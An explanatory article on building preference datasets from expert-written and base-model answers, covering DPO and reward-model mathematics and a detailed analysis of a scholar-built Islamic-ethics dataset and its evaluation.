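# Building preference datasets from expert answers and base-model answers

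## What a preference pair is and where its two answers come from

A preference dataset pairs each prompt with two answers, one marked as better and the other as worse. Developers use these datasets to train a language model that already writes fluently to give answers like the better ones more often. In fields such as medicine or religious scholarship, where a lay reader cannot easily tell a good answer from one that only sounds good, dataset builders often get the better answer from an expert and the worse one from a language model.

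In an invented example of a preference pair, a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a sore knee and asks whether she can take ibuprofen. A pharmacist writes: "Better not. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, and warfarin makes any bleed harder to stop. Try paracetamol first, and tell your clinic if you need it for more than a few days." A language model produces: "Ibuprofen is generally safe for short-term knee pain. Take it with food and consult your doctor if the pain persists."

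A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers. The pharmacist's answer is the chosen one, and the base model's is the rejected one. "Base model" here means the model before the training under discussion. A model with no instruction training is called a pretrained model.

### How training uses the pair

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the pharmacist's answer. It adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to raise the probability π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) that the model produces the example answer y to the prompt x. Training lowers the loss, which is −log π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) averaged over the examples. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as imitation that shrinks the gap between the expert's distribution of answers and the model's. The SFT loss has no term that specifically penalizes the ibuprofen advice.

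Preference methods use both answers, and most of them rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each answer a hidden score, or reward, r(x,y), and makes the chance of preferring one answer depend on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

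Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A reward model is a language model refitted to output this single score. Its training minimises −log σ(r(x,y<sub>w</sub>) − r(x,y<sub>l</sub>)), where y<sub>w</sub> is the chosen answer and y<sub>l</sub> the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score. A penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to a frozen copy of itself, the reference model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

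Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the RLHF problem. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e<sup>r/β</sup> and divides by a normalising constant Z(x), a sum over every possible answer that is too expensive to estimate. Solving that equation for the reward gives β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) + β log Z(x). Both answers in a pair share one prompt, so the Z terms cancel when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

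$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here h(y) is an answer's log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the reference model. The margin is h(y<sub>w</sub>) − h(y<sub>l</sub>), and it measures how much training has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's. The logistic function converts the margin, scaled by β, into the probability of the recorded label, −log turns that probability into a penalty, and 𝔼 averages the penalty over the dataset. A small β lets the model move further from the reference before the penalty levels off.

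At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, the pharmacist's answer gains 4 units of log-probability and the ibuprofen answer loses 6. The margin is then 10, which β scales to 1, and since σ(1) is 0.73, the loss falls to 0.31. The loss would be the same if the pharmacist's answer had lost 2 units and the other had lost 12, because it depends only on the difference. Each training step also weights a pair by how badly the model still misorders it, and in this example the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without the weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

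The formula has no term for who wrote either answer or how anyone chose between them, but the answers' origin still matters. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the distribution of answers DPO converges to depends on the distributions of the chosen and rejected answers. The standard recipe in *Direct Preference Optimization* samples both answers from the reference model and asks people to label them. When existing data comes from another source, as answers written from scratch by experts always do, the same paper advises running SFT on the chosen answers first and using the result as the reference model, which narrows the mismatch between the reference model and the source of the data.

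### How an expert answer comes about

An expert answer is one that a qualified person wrote, edited or approved, and these take very different amounts of work. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), specialists in Islamic thought could write an answer from scratch, edit a model's draft or adapt material from outside sources. They also adopted some model outputs word for word, and these make up 543 of the 2,782 answers (19.5%) in the fine-tuning set. The paper counts the other 80.5% as human-written, but that category can include lightly edited drafts, so the figure overstates how much of the prose is the specialists' own.

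How the expert's answer is produced affects which differences DPO learns from. If the pharmacist had corrected the model's draft, the two answers would share most of their wording, and the margin would depend on the sentence about safety. Because the pharmacist wrote from scratch, the answers differ in nearly every word, including many that have nothing to do with bleeding. When an expert approves an answer unchanged, the expert contributes only the choice of that answer, not its wording.

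Machine-learning papers use "expert" more loosely. In the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, the expert who provides the demonstrations is usually human but may be a large, well-aligned model such as GPT-4. "Gold answer" and "reference response" are even looser, since neither term implies that a qualified person saw the text.

### Which model supplies the rejected answer

The most direct source of rejected answers is the model being trained. Answers sampled from it are called on-policy, and the argument for using them is that training should suppress the errors this model makes. The model changes during training, so in practice many rejected answers come from an earlier version of it. Some self-play methods address this by sampling new answers each round.

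A weaker model can also fill the role. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) took chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from a sibling half its size, and used the pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Rejected answers can also come from a stronger model. Sencar and colleagues built a platform that displayed three answers to each prompt, one from a commercial frontier model and two from locally hosted models, including the model they meant to align. An unacceptable answer from any of the three could become a rejected answer. Rejecting a stronger model's answer is a riskier use of an expert's time. The model being trained may never have been likely to produce that text, and if the expert misjudged it, training pushes the model away from an answer better than its own.

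*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offers some evidence that it matters which model generates the answers. It repeated its whole pipeline for EuroLLM-9B with data generated by a different model, aya-3B. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points over the starting model and often stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas on-policy data, generated by the model being trained, had won in 10 of 14 settings. This experiment replaced all the generated data, so it does not isolate the effect of the rejected answers.

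### Labels by authorship and judged labels

Each pair also needs a label for which answer is better. A label by authorship marks the expert's answer as chosen because an expert wrote it, without comparing the two answers. A judged label comes from a person or model that compared them.

Labelling answers by who wrote them, or by trusting a reference text, scales easily. *TOUMAII* (2026) describes 4.5 million pairs for teaching models to call software tools. Its pipeline checks that two responses are not equal, then marks the one from an existing dataset as chosen and the one from a generator model as rejected. A later filter drops pairs in which the rejected response does not measurably deviate from the reference, but, as the paper acknowledges, deviation does not prove an error. Labelling this way can produce many pairs that differ only in style. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara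 (2026) paired gold answers with their model's own samples, and a judge model found that about two thirds of the rejected samples agreed with the gold answer on the facts.

Judged labels come from people or from models. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares public collections of human preferences with pairs that Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT generated and Qwen-3-32B labelled.

Some specialised datasets don't fully fit either description. *MentalHospital* (2026), on psychiatric consultations, trains an evaluator model in a stage it calls expert-guided DPO. The evaluator produces five candidate assessments of a hard case. Those whose score equals a reference score become chosen answers, and the rest become rejected answers. The expert judgment is in the reference score, and a model wrote both answers in full. In the Islamic-ethics project, specialists rated each model answer as great, acceptable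 or unacceptable, and only unacceptable answers could be used as rejected ones. The specialists had therefore judged each rejected answer, but on its own, before its replacement existed.

### Same-source and different-source pairs

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) sorts preference datasets by whether both answers come from one source and whether a judge or a fixed rule labels each pair. Three types are common.

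- **SS-RM** (same source, reward-model preference): one model writes both answers and a reward model picks the better.
- **DS-RM** (different sources, reward-model preference): two models or two people write the answers and a reward model or a model judge picks.
- **DS-Fix** (different sources, fixed preference): the answer from the source with the better reputation always wins.

A dataset that pairs an expert's answer with a base model's and labels by authorship is DS-Fix.

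To compare the types, Huang and Goyal used 60,000 general chat prompts. For DS-RM, they drew one answer to each prompt from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. For DS-Fix, they kept the same texts but always marked Gemma's as chosen. The reward model had scored Gemma's answer higher in about 70% of pairs, so the labels in the two datasets differ on roughly 30%. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's.

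| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| SS-RM, the model's own answers | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| DS-RM | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| DS-Fix | 13.3% | 10.3% |

DS-Fix left the model below its starting point in six of eight cases, counting four benchmark measures for each of these two models. DS-RM and DS-Fix can be compared directly because only their labels differ. SS-RM's lead is harder to interpret because the reward model chose the best and worst of five samples, while the other types had one sample from each source.

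Huang and Goyal's explanation is that a pair teaches well when the differences one wants make up a large share of all its differences. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, divides the gap in reward by the distance between the texts:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here r<sub>Δ</sub> is the reward gap, e<sub>Δ</sub> is the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and p<sub>Δ</sub> is the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. A token is a word or part of one. Across training sets, the measure had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval. DS-Fix scored lowest and had long distances and a small average reward gap.

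Fixed labels can still work. Geng and colleagues always preferred the larger model's answer, without using a judge, and matched the benchmark average of Tülu 3, an open model whose preference data relied on GPT-4o as judge. Their two models came from one family, which probably kept irrelevant differences small, whereas Gemma and Mistral differed consistently in habits such as emoji use. In the later *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), however, pairs from three fixed couples of a stronger and a weaker model raised Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's average over seven benchmarks by 0.15 to 1.32 points, while a mixed preference dataset raised it by 3.18. *Olmo 3* (2025) combined pairs labelled by model strength with pairs judged by a GPT model and found that the gains were complementary.

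An expert and a base model are very different sources, so pairs of their answers fall at the unfavourable end of Huang and Goyal's distance scale. But an expert may be right far more often than Gemma beat Mistral, and we can't tell from results on general chat prompts how much that would make up for the distance.

### Human references against model outputs, 2020 to 2022

Comparing human-written answers with model outputs predates DPO, though the early results came from models far weaker than today's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts that the posters had summarised themselves. Paid labelers compared pairs of summaries drawn from several candidates, including the poster's own. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on their feedback to the human ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised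 model ten times the size. Length explained part of the preference, and the human writers were ordinary Reddit users, so the result is little evidence about experts.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, kept human-written demonstrations separate from comparisons of model outputs. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, which were used for SFT, and ranked four to nine model outputs at a time on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. The team used the demonstrations in reward modeling only to shift the scores so that human-written answers averaged 0. A month later, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) compared model summaries with human ones. Evaluators preferred GPT-3's summaries to the human ones 19% of the time and InstructGPT's 35% of the time. A model fine-tuned on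 summaries revised using written human feedback reached 51%, level with the human writers, with only 100 pieces of feedback.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Labelers in the instruction-following work agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and researchers in the summarisation work 73%. Raw percentages like these flatter the raters, since two people who tossed coins over two answers would agree half the time. Kappa subtracts that luck:

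$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. If raters agree on 45% of items and chance alone would give 35%, kappa is (0.45 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.15. If chance agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' labelers was 50%, their 72.6% agreement rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

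For the same rate of agreement, kappa is much lower when one side of a comparison usually wins. Two raters who each favour the expert's answer nine times in ten would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters. Sencar and colleagues obtained a value of 0.142 when three senior scholars compared answers from the team's trained models, with four possible verdicts on each pair.

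## Islamic ethics: seven scholars write the preferred answers

In the Islamic-ethics project described above, Sencar and colleagues built a dataset called NADA (Normative Alignment Data) to teach a language model to answer by one written framework, which draws on Islamic ethics, theology and jurisprudence. Seven scholars spent about a year producing 2,782 examples for SFT and 5,386 preference pairs, in Arabic and English. The team then trained models with and without each part of the data, and three senior scholars compared the models' answers blind. The SFT examples changed the answers a great deal, but the gain from the preference pairs was too small to distinguish from chance.

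### The framework

Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar funded the scholars' work. The university lists a "dataset for multiplex ethics" among the aims of its project *Advancing Qatar's AI Landscape*, which is dated June 2024 to March 2026 in its research-database entry.

Recep Şentürk, a scholar at the university's College of Islamic Studies and a co-author of the dataset, uses the term "multiplex". In *Multiplexity* (2023), he offers it as a translation of the Arabic *marātib* (levels). He argues that the Islamic disciplines form one system in which each has its own method: philosophy and theology rely on reasoning, Sufism on spiritual experience. He accepts sense perception, reason and revelation as legitimate sources of knowledge, and contrasts this with "uniplex" views such as positivism, which recognise only one kind of knowledge. *WorldView-Bench* (2025) uses the same idea to audit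 whether language models draw on more than one cultural perspective.

The framework behind NADA is more practical. The senior scholars developed it and kept refining it during the work. It sets out principles rather than a verdict for every question. An answer should be factually accurate, and relevant Islamic concepts should shape its reasoning from the start, not just appear as references added to an answer reached on other grounds. It should separate facts, moral judgments and historical observations. It should also acknowledge scholarly disagreement and distinguish consensus from majority and minority positions. An answer may decline to prescribe where the sources leave room for personal choice, and it may question assumptions in the prompt, such as what counts as harm or autonomy.

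Sencar and colleagues state that the framework does not represent the distribution of opinion among Muslims. A model trained on NADA can therefore be judged only by the standard of the people who wrote the dataset. Answers also need more words to satisfy most of these principles, which complicates the test results.

### From a failed answer to a training example

The seven scholars all had doctorates or were working towards one. They formed three teams, each led by a senior scholar with more than 15 years of academic experience. The project paid the scholars per sample.

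Each team wrote its own prompts, drawing on public debates, questions that come up in classrooms and communities, and topics they knew language models handled badly. Sometimes an expert started with a distinction that a good answer should make, such as the one between scholarly consensus and legitimate disagreement, and then wrote a question to test whether the models made it.

The platform showed the three models' answers side by side in random order. The developers had considered including more models, but reading many long answers at once tired the experts. The expert labelled each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable. The team kept a prompt only if at least one answer was unacceptable.

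In an invented example, a user asks whether a Muslim may buy a house with an ordinary mortgage. The first model replies only that interest is forbidden. The second calls it a personal decision and recommends a financial adviser. The third explains that most scholars consider mortgage interest forbidden but some allow it in cases of need, and it gives each side's arguments. An expert might mark the first answer unacceptable for ignoring a recognised disagreement, the second unacceptable for avoiding the question, and the third acceptable. The expert then writes a fuller answer in a separate web form. Software later pairs the expert's answer with each of the two unacceptable ones, and can also pair the third model's answer with them.

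The experts wrote an answer from scratch when the models' answers had basic errors or missed an essential distinction, and edited a model's answer when it was a good starting point. When they used outside sources, including primary texts and academic literature, they usually worked the material into their own explanation.

The pairs came from the logs, so nobody had to annotate preferences separately, which saved a lot of expert time. But every pair sets a satisfactory answer against an unacceptable one. If an expert marked one answer great and another acceptable, the pairing rule did not use that preference. The data therefore shows little about the difference between a decent answer and an excellent one, except where an expert's replacement is paired with an answer that was almost acceptable.

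Members of each team reviewed one another's answers, and team leads periodically reviewed the other teams' work. When reviewers could not agree on the preferred answer, they dropped the example. Sencar and colleagues report that this happened in a small number of cases, typically on questions with several plausible interpretations. Dropping these examples makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes some of the hardest questions from a dataset meant to teach a model how to handle disagreement.

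A language model, Gemma3-27B, rated the finished answers for general qualities such as clarity and completeness, and team leads looked again at those with low ratings. A language model also corrected grammar, formatting and style, but was restricted to surface edits. A language model then translated the examples so that each exists in both languages. A validation tool searched the translations for passages from the Qur'an and hadith, the reports of the Prophet's words and deeds, and replaced them with verified text. Team members checked 50 translated samples from each team, 150 in all, for changes in meaning.

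As a result, the scholars' own wording remains in at most one of the two languages, and a model has polished even that version. The polishing may have improved the pairs. It makes an expert's prose more like a model's in grammar and layout, so a larger share of the difference between the two answers is in their substance.

### What the dataset contains

The 2,782 SFT answers cover 2,546 distinct prompts because experts sometimes gave more than one answer to the same question.

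| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | 1,296 | 837 | 413 |
| SFT answers | 1,303 | 1,060 | 419 |
| Answers taken verbatim from a model | 0.2% | 47.3% | 9.5% |
| Answers that Gemma3-27B rated excellent | 92.2% | 22.2% | 11.7% |

Verbatim model answers make up 19.5% of the total, but Team 2 supplied about 500 of the 543. In nearly half of that team's examples, the model being trained therefore learns to imitate another model's text.

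The preference data covers 2,243 of the prompts, with an average of 2.4 pairs each. It contains 2,357 distinct chosen answers and 5,329 distinct rejected ones. Almost 96% of the prompts have exactly one chosen answer. About 58% have two rejected answers, and a third have three. Three rejected answers usually mean that every model shown had failed. Sencar and colleagues class the chosen answer as expert-authored in 4,899 pairs (91.0%), and a model wrote it in the other 487.

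The remaining 303 prompts have SFT answers but no pairs, because no expert explicitly marked a model's answer to them as unacceptable. This seems inconsistent with the selection rule, under which each prompt should have had at least one unacceptable answer. Either the experts made exceptions or some labels are missing from the logs. The missing pairs may also explain why model-written answers are rarer among the pairs than in the SFT data, since an expert who adopted a model's answer may have had less reason to reject the others.

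The topics are uneven:

| Topic | Share of distinct prompts |
|---|---|
| Theology and religion | 42.1% |
| Politics and society | 16.1% |
| Women's rights and gender | 10.4% |
| Bioethics and medicine | 10.4% |
| Culture and lifestyle | 6.9% |
| Science and technology | 4.0% |
| Law and punishment | 3.9% |
| The Prophet's life | 3.2% |
| Economics and finance | 3.1% |

These shares reflect what the scholars chose to ask and where models failed, so they don't measure how often real users raise each subject. Only 79 prompts cover economics and finance, so the mortgage question would have few related prompts.

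The teams also tended to write about different subjects. Sencar and colleagues turned every prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and looked at each prompt's ten nearest neighbours. On average, 79.6% of these came from the same team, compared with the 39.4% expected if the teams had mixed at random. The teams do overlap, since a standard measure of how cleanly groups separate was only 0.04 on a scale that runs to 1. Theology makes up 56% of Team 2's prompts. Team 1 ranged more widely, with 24% on politics and society and 19% on bioethics, and wrote about 100 questions on the history and ideas of Zionism. Team 3 concentrated on misconceptions about Islam (36%) and the Prophet's life (17%), a subject the other teams hardly touched.

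So a model trained on NADA learns about the Prophet's life mostly from Team 3 and about bioethics largely from Team 1. Any habit peculiar to a team, such as its typical answer length or how readily it accepts a model's text, is concentrated in that team's subjects. The three independent teams give the dataset a variety of views, but the model may have learned about a given question from only one of them.

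### The test

Sencar and colleagues did not simply fine-tune a finished chatbot on the new data. They mixed NADA into a full training pipeline, the one that Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Fanar 2.0*, describe for a 27-billion-parameter Arabic model. For this experiment they used a smaller model, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that had received further pretraining on 50 billion tokens of Arabic and English text. It went through SFT on about 2.94 million examples and then DPO on about 195,000 pairs. Both totals include NADA. The team trained three versions:

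- Baseline used the pipeline's existing data, without NADA.
- SFT-Only added NADA's SFT examples and kept the Baseline's preference data.
- SFT+DPO added both the SFT examples and the preference pairs.

Despite its name, the SFT-Only model also went through DPO, on roughly 190,000 pairs from other sources. Comparing it with SFT+DPO therefore shows the effect of adding 5,386 pairs to a large preference dataset, not the effect of preference training itself.

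After the dataset was complete, each team lead wrote 50 new test prompts without first checking whether models failed on them. None appears word for word in the training data, though six closely rephrase a training prompt. Judged by embedding similarity, most of the test prompts are new questions on topics the training data covers. Their median similarity to the nearest training prompt was 0.45, compared with 0.50 between a training prompt and its nearest neighbor in the training data, on a scale where random pairs of training prompts score about 0. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the model handles subjects that NADA leaves out.

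The three leads then judged every comparison. They saw a prompt and two unlabelled answers in random order and chose one of four verdicts: A is better, B is better, a tie between two good answers, or both fail. Their instructions ranked factual correctness first and consistency with the framework second, and treated invented quotations and citations as especially severe errors. The leads were to ignore formatting. Pooling the three leads' judgments gives these results:

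| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline vs SFT-Only | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline vs SFT+DPO | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| SFT-Only vs SFT+DPO | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

To test significance, Sencar and colleagues took the majority verdict on each prompt, dropped prompts without a clear winner, and calculated how likely such a lopsided split would be if the models were equally good. Both wins over the Baseline were significant (p < .001). The advantage of SFT+DPO over SFT-Only was not significant (p = .166), even on a one-sided test, which counts only results in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about .33.

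NADA's 2,782 examples make up less than 0.1% of the SFT mixture, but after training on them the model beat the Baseline more than three times as often as it lost. The size of the gain depended on which team's prompts the leads were judging. SFT-Only won 80.0% of judgments to the Baseline's 6.7% on Team 1's prompts, 40.7% to 16.0% on Team 3's, and 33.3% to 20.7% on Team 2's, where the difference was not significant (p = .076). Without Team 1's prompts, the overall result would be about 37% to 18%.

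That order matches how much the experts wrote themselves. The gain was largest in the subjects of Team 1, which took almost nothing verbatim from models, and smallest in those of Team 2, which took nearly half. Three teams are too few to establish a pattern, and Team 1 also contributed the most prompts. Still, the result fits the idea that models learn more from answers experts write than from answers experts only approve.

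Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. On PalmX Islamic, a multiple-choice test of Islamic knowledge, the Baseline scored 74.21% and both NADA-trained models 74.01%. On the companion test of cultural knowledge, scores rose from 58.05% to 58.80% with the SFT data and to 59.10% when the pairs were added. Scores on the Arabic version of MMMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed between 43.1% and 43.6%. So the training did no broad damage, and the trained models' advantage did not come from more factual knowledge, at least of the kind multiple-choice tests measure. The models seem to have learned how to put together the kind of answer the scholars wanted.

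The experts still found faults in the answers. Some consisted of correct statements but left out a distinction on which the question depended. Some sounded certain about contested matters, while others dwelt on disagreement instead of taking a position. A few gave an Islamic framing to questions that had nothing to do with Islam, or were written in the first person as if by a believer. Sencar and colleagues do not trace these faults to any part of the data. The selection rule may have contributed to the misplaced framing. The experts discarded a prompt whenever all three models had handled it well, which could have removed ordinary questions where a plain answer was right.

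### How far the scholars agreed

Kappa was 0.142 overall, 0.183 for Baseline against SFT-Only, 0.151 for Baseline against SFT+DPO, and 0.036 for SFT-Only against SFT+DPO. These kappas and the verdict shares imply that two scholars gave the same verdict about 46% of the time in the Baseline against SFT-Only comparison, where chance would give 34%, and about 30% of the time in the SFT-Only against SFT+DPO comparison, where chance would give 28%. Only the latter comparison isolates the effect of the preference pairs, and there one scholar's verdict on a prompt was almost no help in predicting another's.

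Some of this comes from how strictly the leads marked. When comparing SFT-Only with SFT+DPO, Team 1's lead failed both answers on 29.3% of prompts and called half of all prompts ties. Team 2's lead failed both on 0.7%. Two people who prefer the same answers but set different pass marks would often disagree under a four-way scheme.

Sencar and colleagues argue that judges can differ on individual prompts and still agree on which model is better overall. A study of legal tasks supports this in general. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated answers to 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality and asked practising attorneys to compare them. By the study's per-judgment measure, the attorneys' choices matched the intended order only about 67% of the time. Rankings based on the combined comparisons followed that order closely, with an average rank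 correlation of 0.908. Combining noisy judgments can therefore produce a reliable ranking when there is a real difference in quality.

The argument holds for the wins over the Baseline, since each of the three leads separately preferred both NADA-trained models by a significant margin. It is weaker for the comparison between SFT+DPO and SFT-Only, because the leads did not all prefer the same model. Sencar and colleagues describe the direction as consistent across all three, but Team 1's lead preferred SFT-Only in 10.7% of cases and SFT+DPO in 10.0%. Team 2's lead favoured SFT+DPO by 37.3% to 24.0%, the only significant result of the three, and Team 3's lead favoured it by 36.7% to 28.0%.

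The training labels may also be inconsistent. In the test, the three leads often disagreed about which answers were good enough, even though they had developed the framework together. During data collection, experts used the same framework to sort answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Team review covered the finished answers, and Sencar and colleagues report no agreement figure for the experts' labels. If the experts' standards varied as much as the leads' did later, some rejected answers would have passed with a different expert.

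### Did the leads favour their own prompts?

The same three leads shaped the framework, supervised the training answers, wrote the test prompts and judged the results. Hiding the models' names guards against some bias, but a lead who had spent a year reviewing curated answers might recognise their style in a model's output. Sencar and colleagues could not test for this, but they did check whether each lead judged answers differently when the prompts came from their own team.

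All three team leads gave the NADA-trained models significantly different win rates on their own team's prompts than on the other teams' prompts. Across the three comparisons, Team 1's lead chose these models on 50.0% of own-team prompts and 20.7% of the others. The other two leads chose them less often on their own teams' prompts: 45.0% against 61.9% for Team 2's lead, and 47.3% against 65.3% for Team 3's. Sencar and colleagues conclude that the leads did not consistently favour their own prompts, but add that they cannot separate the judges' habits from differences between the prompt sets.

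Their detailed results allow a partial separation. The table shows how often each lead preferred SFT-Only to the Baseline.

| Judge | Team 1's prompts | Team 2's prompts | Team 3's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1's lead | 64% | 18% | 24% |
| Team 2's lead | 94% | 44% | 36% |
| Team 3's lead | 82% | 38% | 62% |

Each of the three leads gave SFT-Only its best score on Team 1's prompts, and Team 1's own lead gave the lowest of those three scores. That lead's apparent favouritism is therefore mostly due to the prompts. The other two leads seem hard on their own prompts mainly because the prompts used for comparison include Team 1's.

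We can allow for both effects by assuming that each judge has a fixed level of generosity and each prompt set a fixed level of difficulty. SFT-Only's win rates on the judges' own prompts are then 0, 4 and 12 points higher than expected for the leads of Teams 1, 2 and 3. For SFT+DPO against the Baseline, they are 4 points higher, 2 lower and 2 lower. Apart from the 12-point excess, which is based on 50 prompts, there is little sign that the leads favoured their own questions. These comparisons don't show whether scholars from outside the project would have preferred the same models.

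### Longer answers

The NADA-trained models wrote much longer answers than the Baseline. SFT-Only averaged 340 words and SFT+DPO averaged 335, compared with 152 for the Baseline. Sencar and colleagues report a ratio of about 2.7, but their averages give about 2.2. SFT-Only's answer was longer than the Baseline's on 79% of prompts, and SFT+DPO's was longer on 89%.

Longer answers also won more often. Sencar and colleagues computed a point-biserial correlation, which relates a number (here the difference in word count) to a two-valued outcome (which model won). It was 0.355 for SFT-Only against the Baseline and 0.245 for SFT+DPO. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.25 for four language models judging news summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs in that study, although it was only 13 or 14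 words longer on average. The scholars' verdicts thus tracked length at least as closely as those of model judges, whose bias toward long answers is a well-known problem.

The comparison is loose, because summaries are expected to be short, while a scholar who asks for context and alternative positions can't get them in 150 words. The judging instructions listed completeness as a criterion, and many of the Baseline's answers failed because they didn't explain enough. Sencar and colleagues make this argument but concede that they cannot rule out a preference for length as such. One check would be to look only at the 30 or so prompts on which SFT-Only's answer was no longer than the Baseline's. If SFT-Only still won most of those, length could not be the main reason for its wins. A stronger test would be to have scholars compare answers that editors had cut to the same length.

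The answers from SFT+DPO and SFT-Only were almost equal in average length, so average length can't explain SFT+DPO's small lead. But SFT+DPO, the model trained with the pairs, gave fewer very short answers and fewer very long ones. The middle half of its answers ran from 207 to 425 words, compared with 145 to 490 for SFT-Only, and its longest answer had 913 words, compared with 2,188. This is one of the clearest differences between the two models, but each was trained only once, so it might not recur.

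### Regressions after preference training

SFT+DPO did slightly worse against the Baseline than SFT-Only had, winning 45.8% of judgments compared with 51.3%, and both answers failed on more prompts. For each prompt that a lead had marked "both fail" for Baseline and SFT+DPO, Sencar and colleagues checked how the same lead had judged Baseline and SFT-Only. Team 1's lead had marked 80.9% of these prompts as double failures in both comparisons, so the questions were too hard for all three models. The overlap was only 4.8% for Team 2's lead and 12.5% for Team 3's, and SFT-Only had won on 28.6% and 62.5% of these prompts respectively. The researchers concluded that DPO had introduced failures on some prompts where SFT-Only had not failed.

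Those percentages are based on few prompts. Team 2's lead marked 21 double failures, and SFT-Only had beaten the Baseline on 6 of them. Team 3's lead marked 16, and SFT-Only had beaten the Baseline on 10. On 14 of the other double failures marked by Team 2's lead, the same lead judged the Baseline's answer better than SFT-Only's or tied with it in a separate comparison, and the instructions reserved ties for two good answers. If the Baseline's answer was the same text in both comparisons, as it appears to have been, the lead failed it in one and passed it in the other. At least for this lead, inconsistent marking seems to account for more of the apparent regressions than DPO does.

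The head-to-head comparison instead slightly favors SFT+DPO. Against the Baseline, SFT-Only and SFT+DPO each won 78% of the judgments that named a winner, so by that measure the preference pairs made no difference.

### Why the pairs added so little

The test may have been too small to detect a modest gain. When comparing SFT-Only with SFT+DPO, the three leads reached a majority on 112 of the 150 prompts, and some of those majorities must have been for a tie or for both answers failing. Judgments that named a winner favoured SFT+DPO by about 57 to 43. Even if all 112 prompts had produced a winner, the test would have detected a real advantage of that size only about 40% of the time. The p-value of .166 is therefore weak evidence that the preference pairs had no effect.

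There is also good reason to expect a small effect. The pairs reuse curated answers from the SFT data, so the model had already been trained on most of the chosen answers, and the pairs mainly added the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues concluded that DPO's results depend primarily on the quality of the chosen answers and less on the rejected ones. But a model can still learn from a pair when imitating its chosen answer no longer helps. In *Olmo 3*, further SFT on answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered every score in the evaluation, while DPO on the same answers, paired with those of a 0.6-billion-parameter sibling, brought strong gains in mathematics and code. The model there learned from the contrast between the answers. NADA's pairs also contain a contrast, since an expert marked the rejected answer as unacceptable, so the reuse of chosen answers can't fully explain a small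 effect.

The kind of contrast may matter more. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs in which the preferred answer always had more sections with bold headings, and the model learned to write more sections. That difference was simple, whereas an expert's answer and a frontier model's answer to a question about inheritance law differ in many ways at once, and the important difference changes from prompt to prompt. Many such pairs would score low on Huang and Goyal's measure, which falls as the distance between two answers grows.

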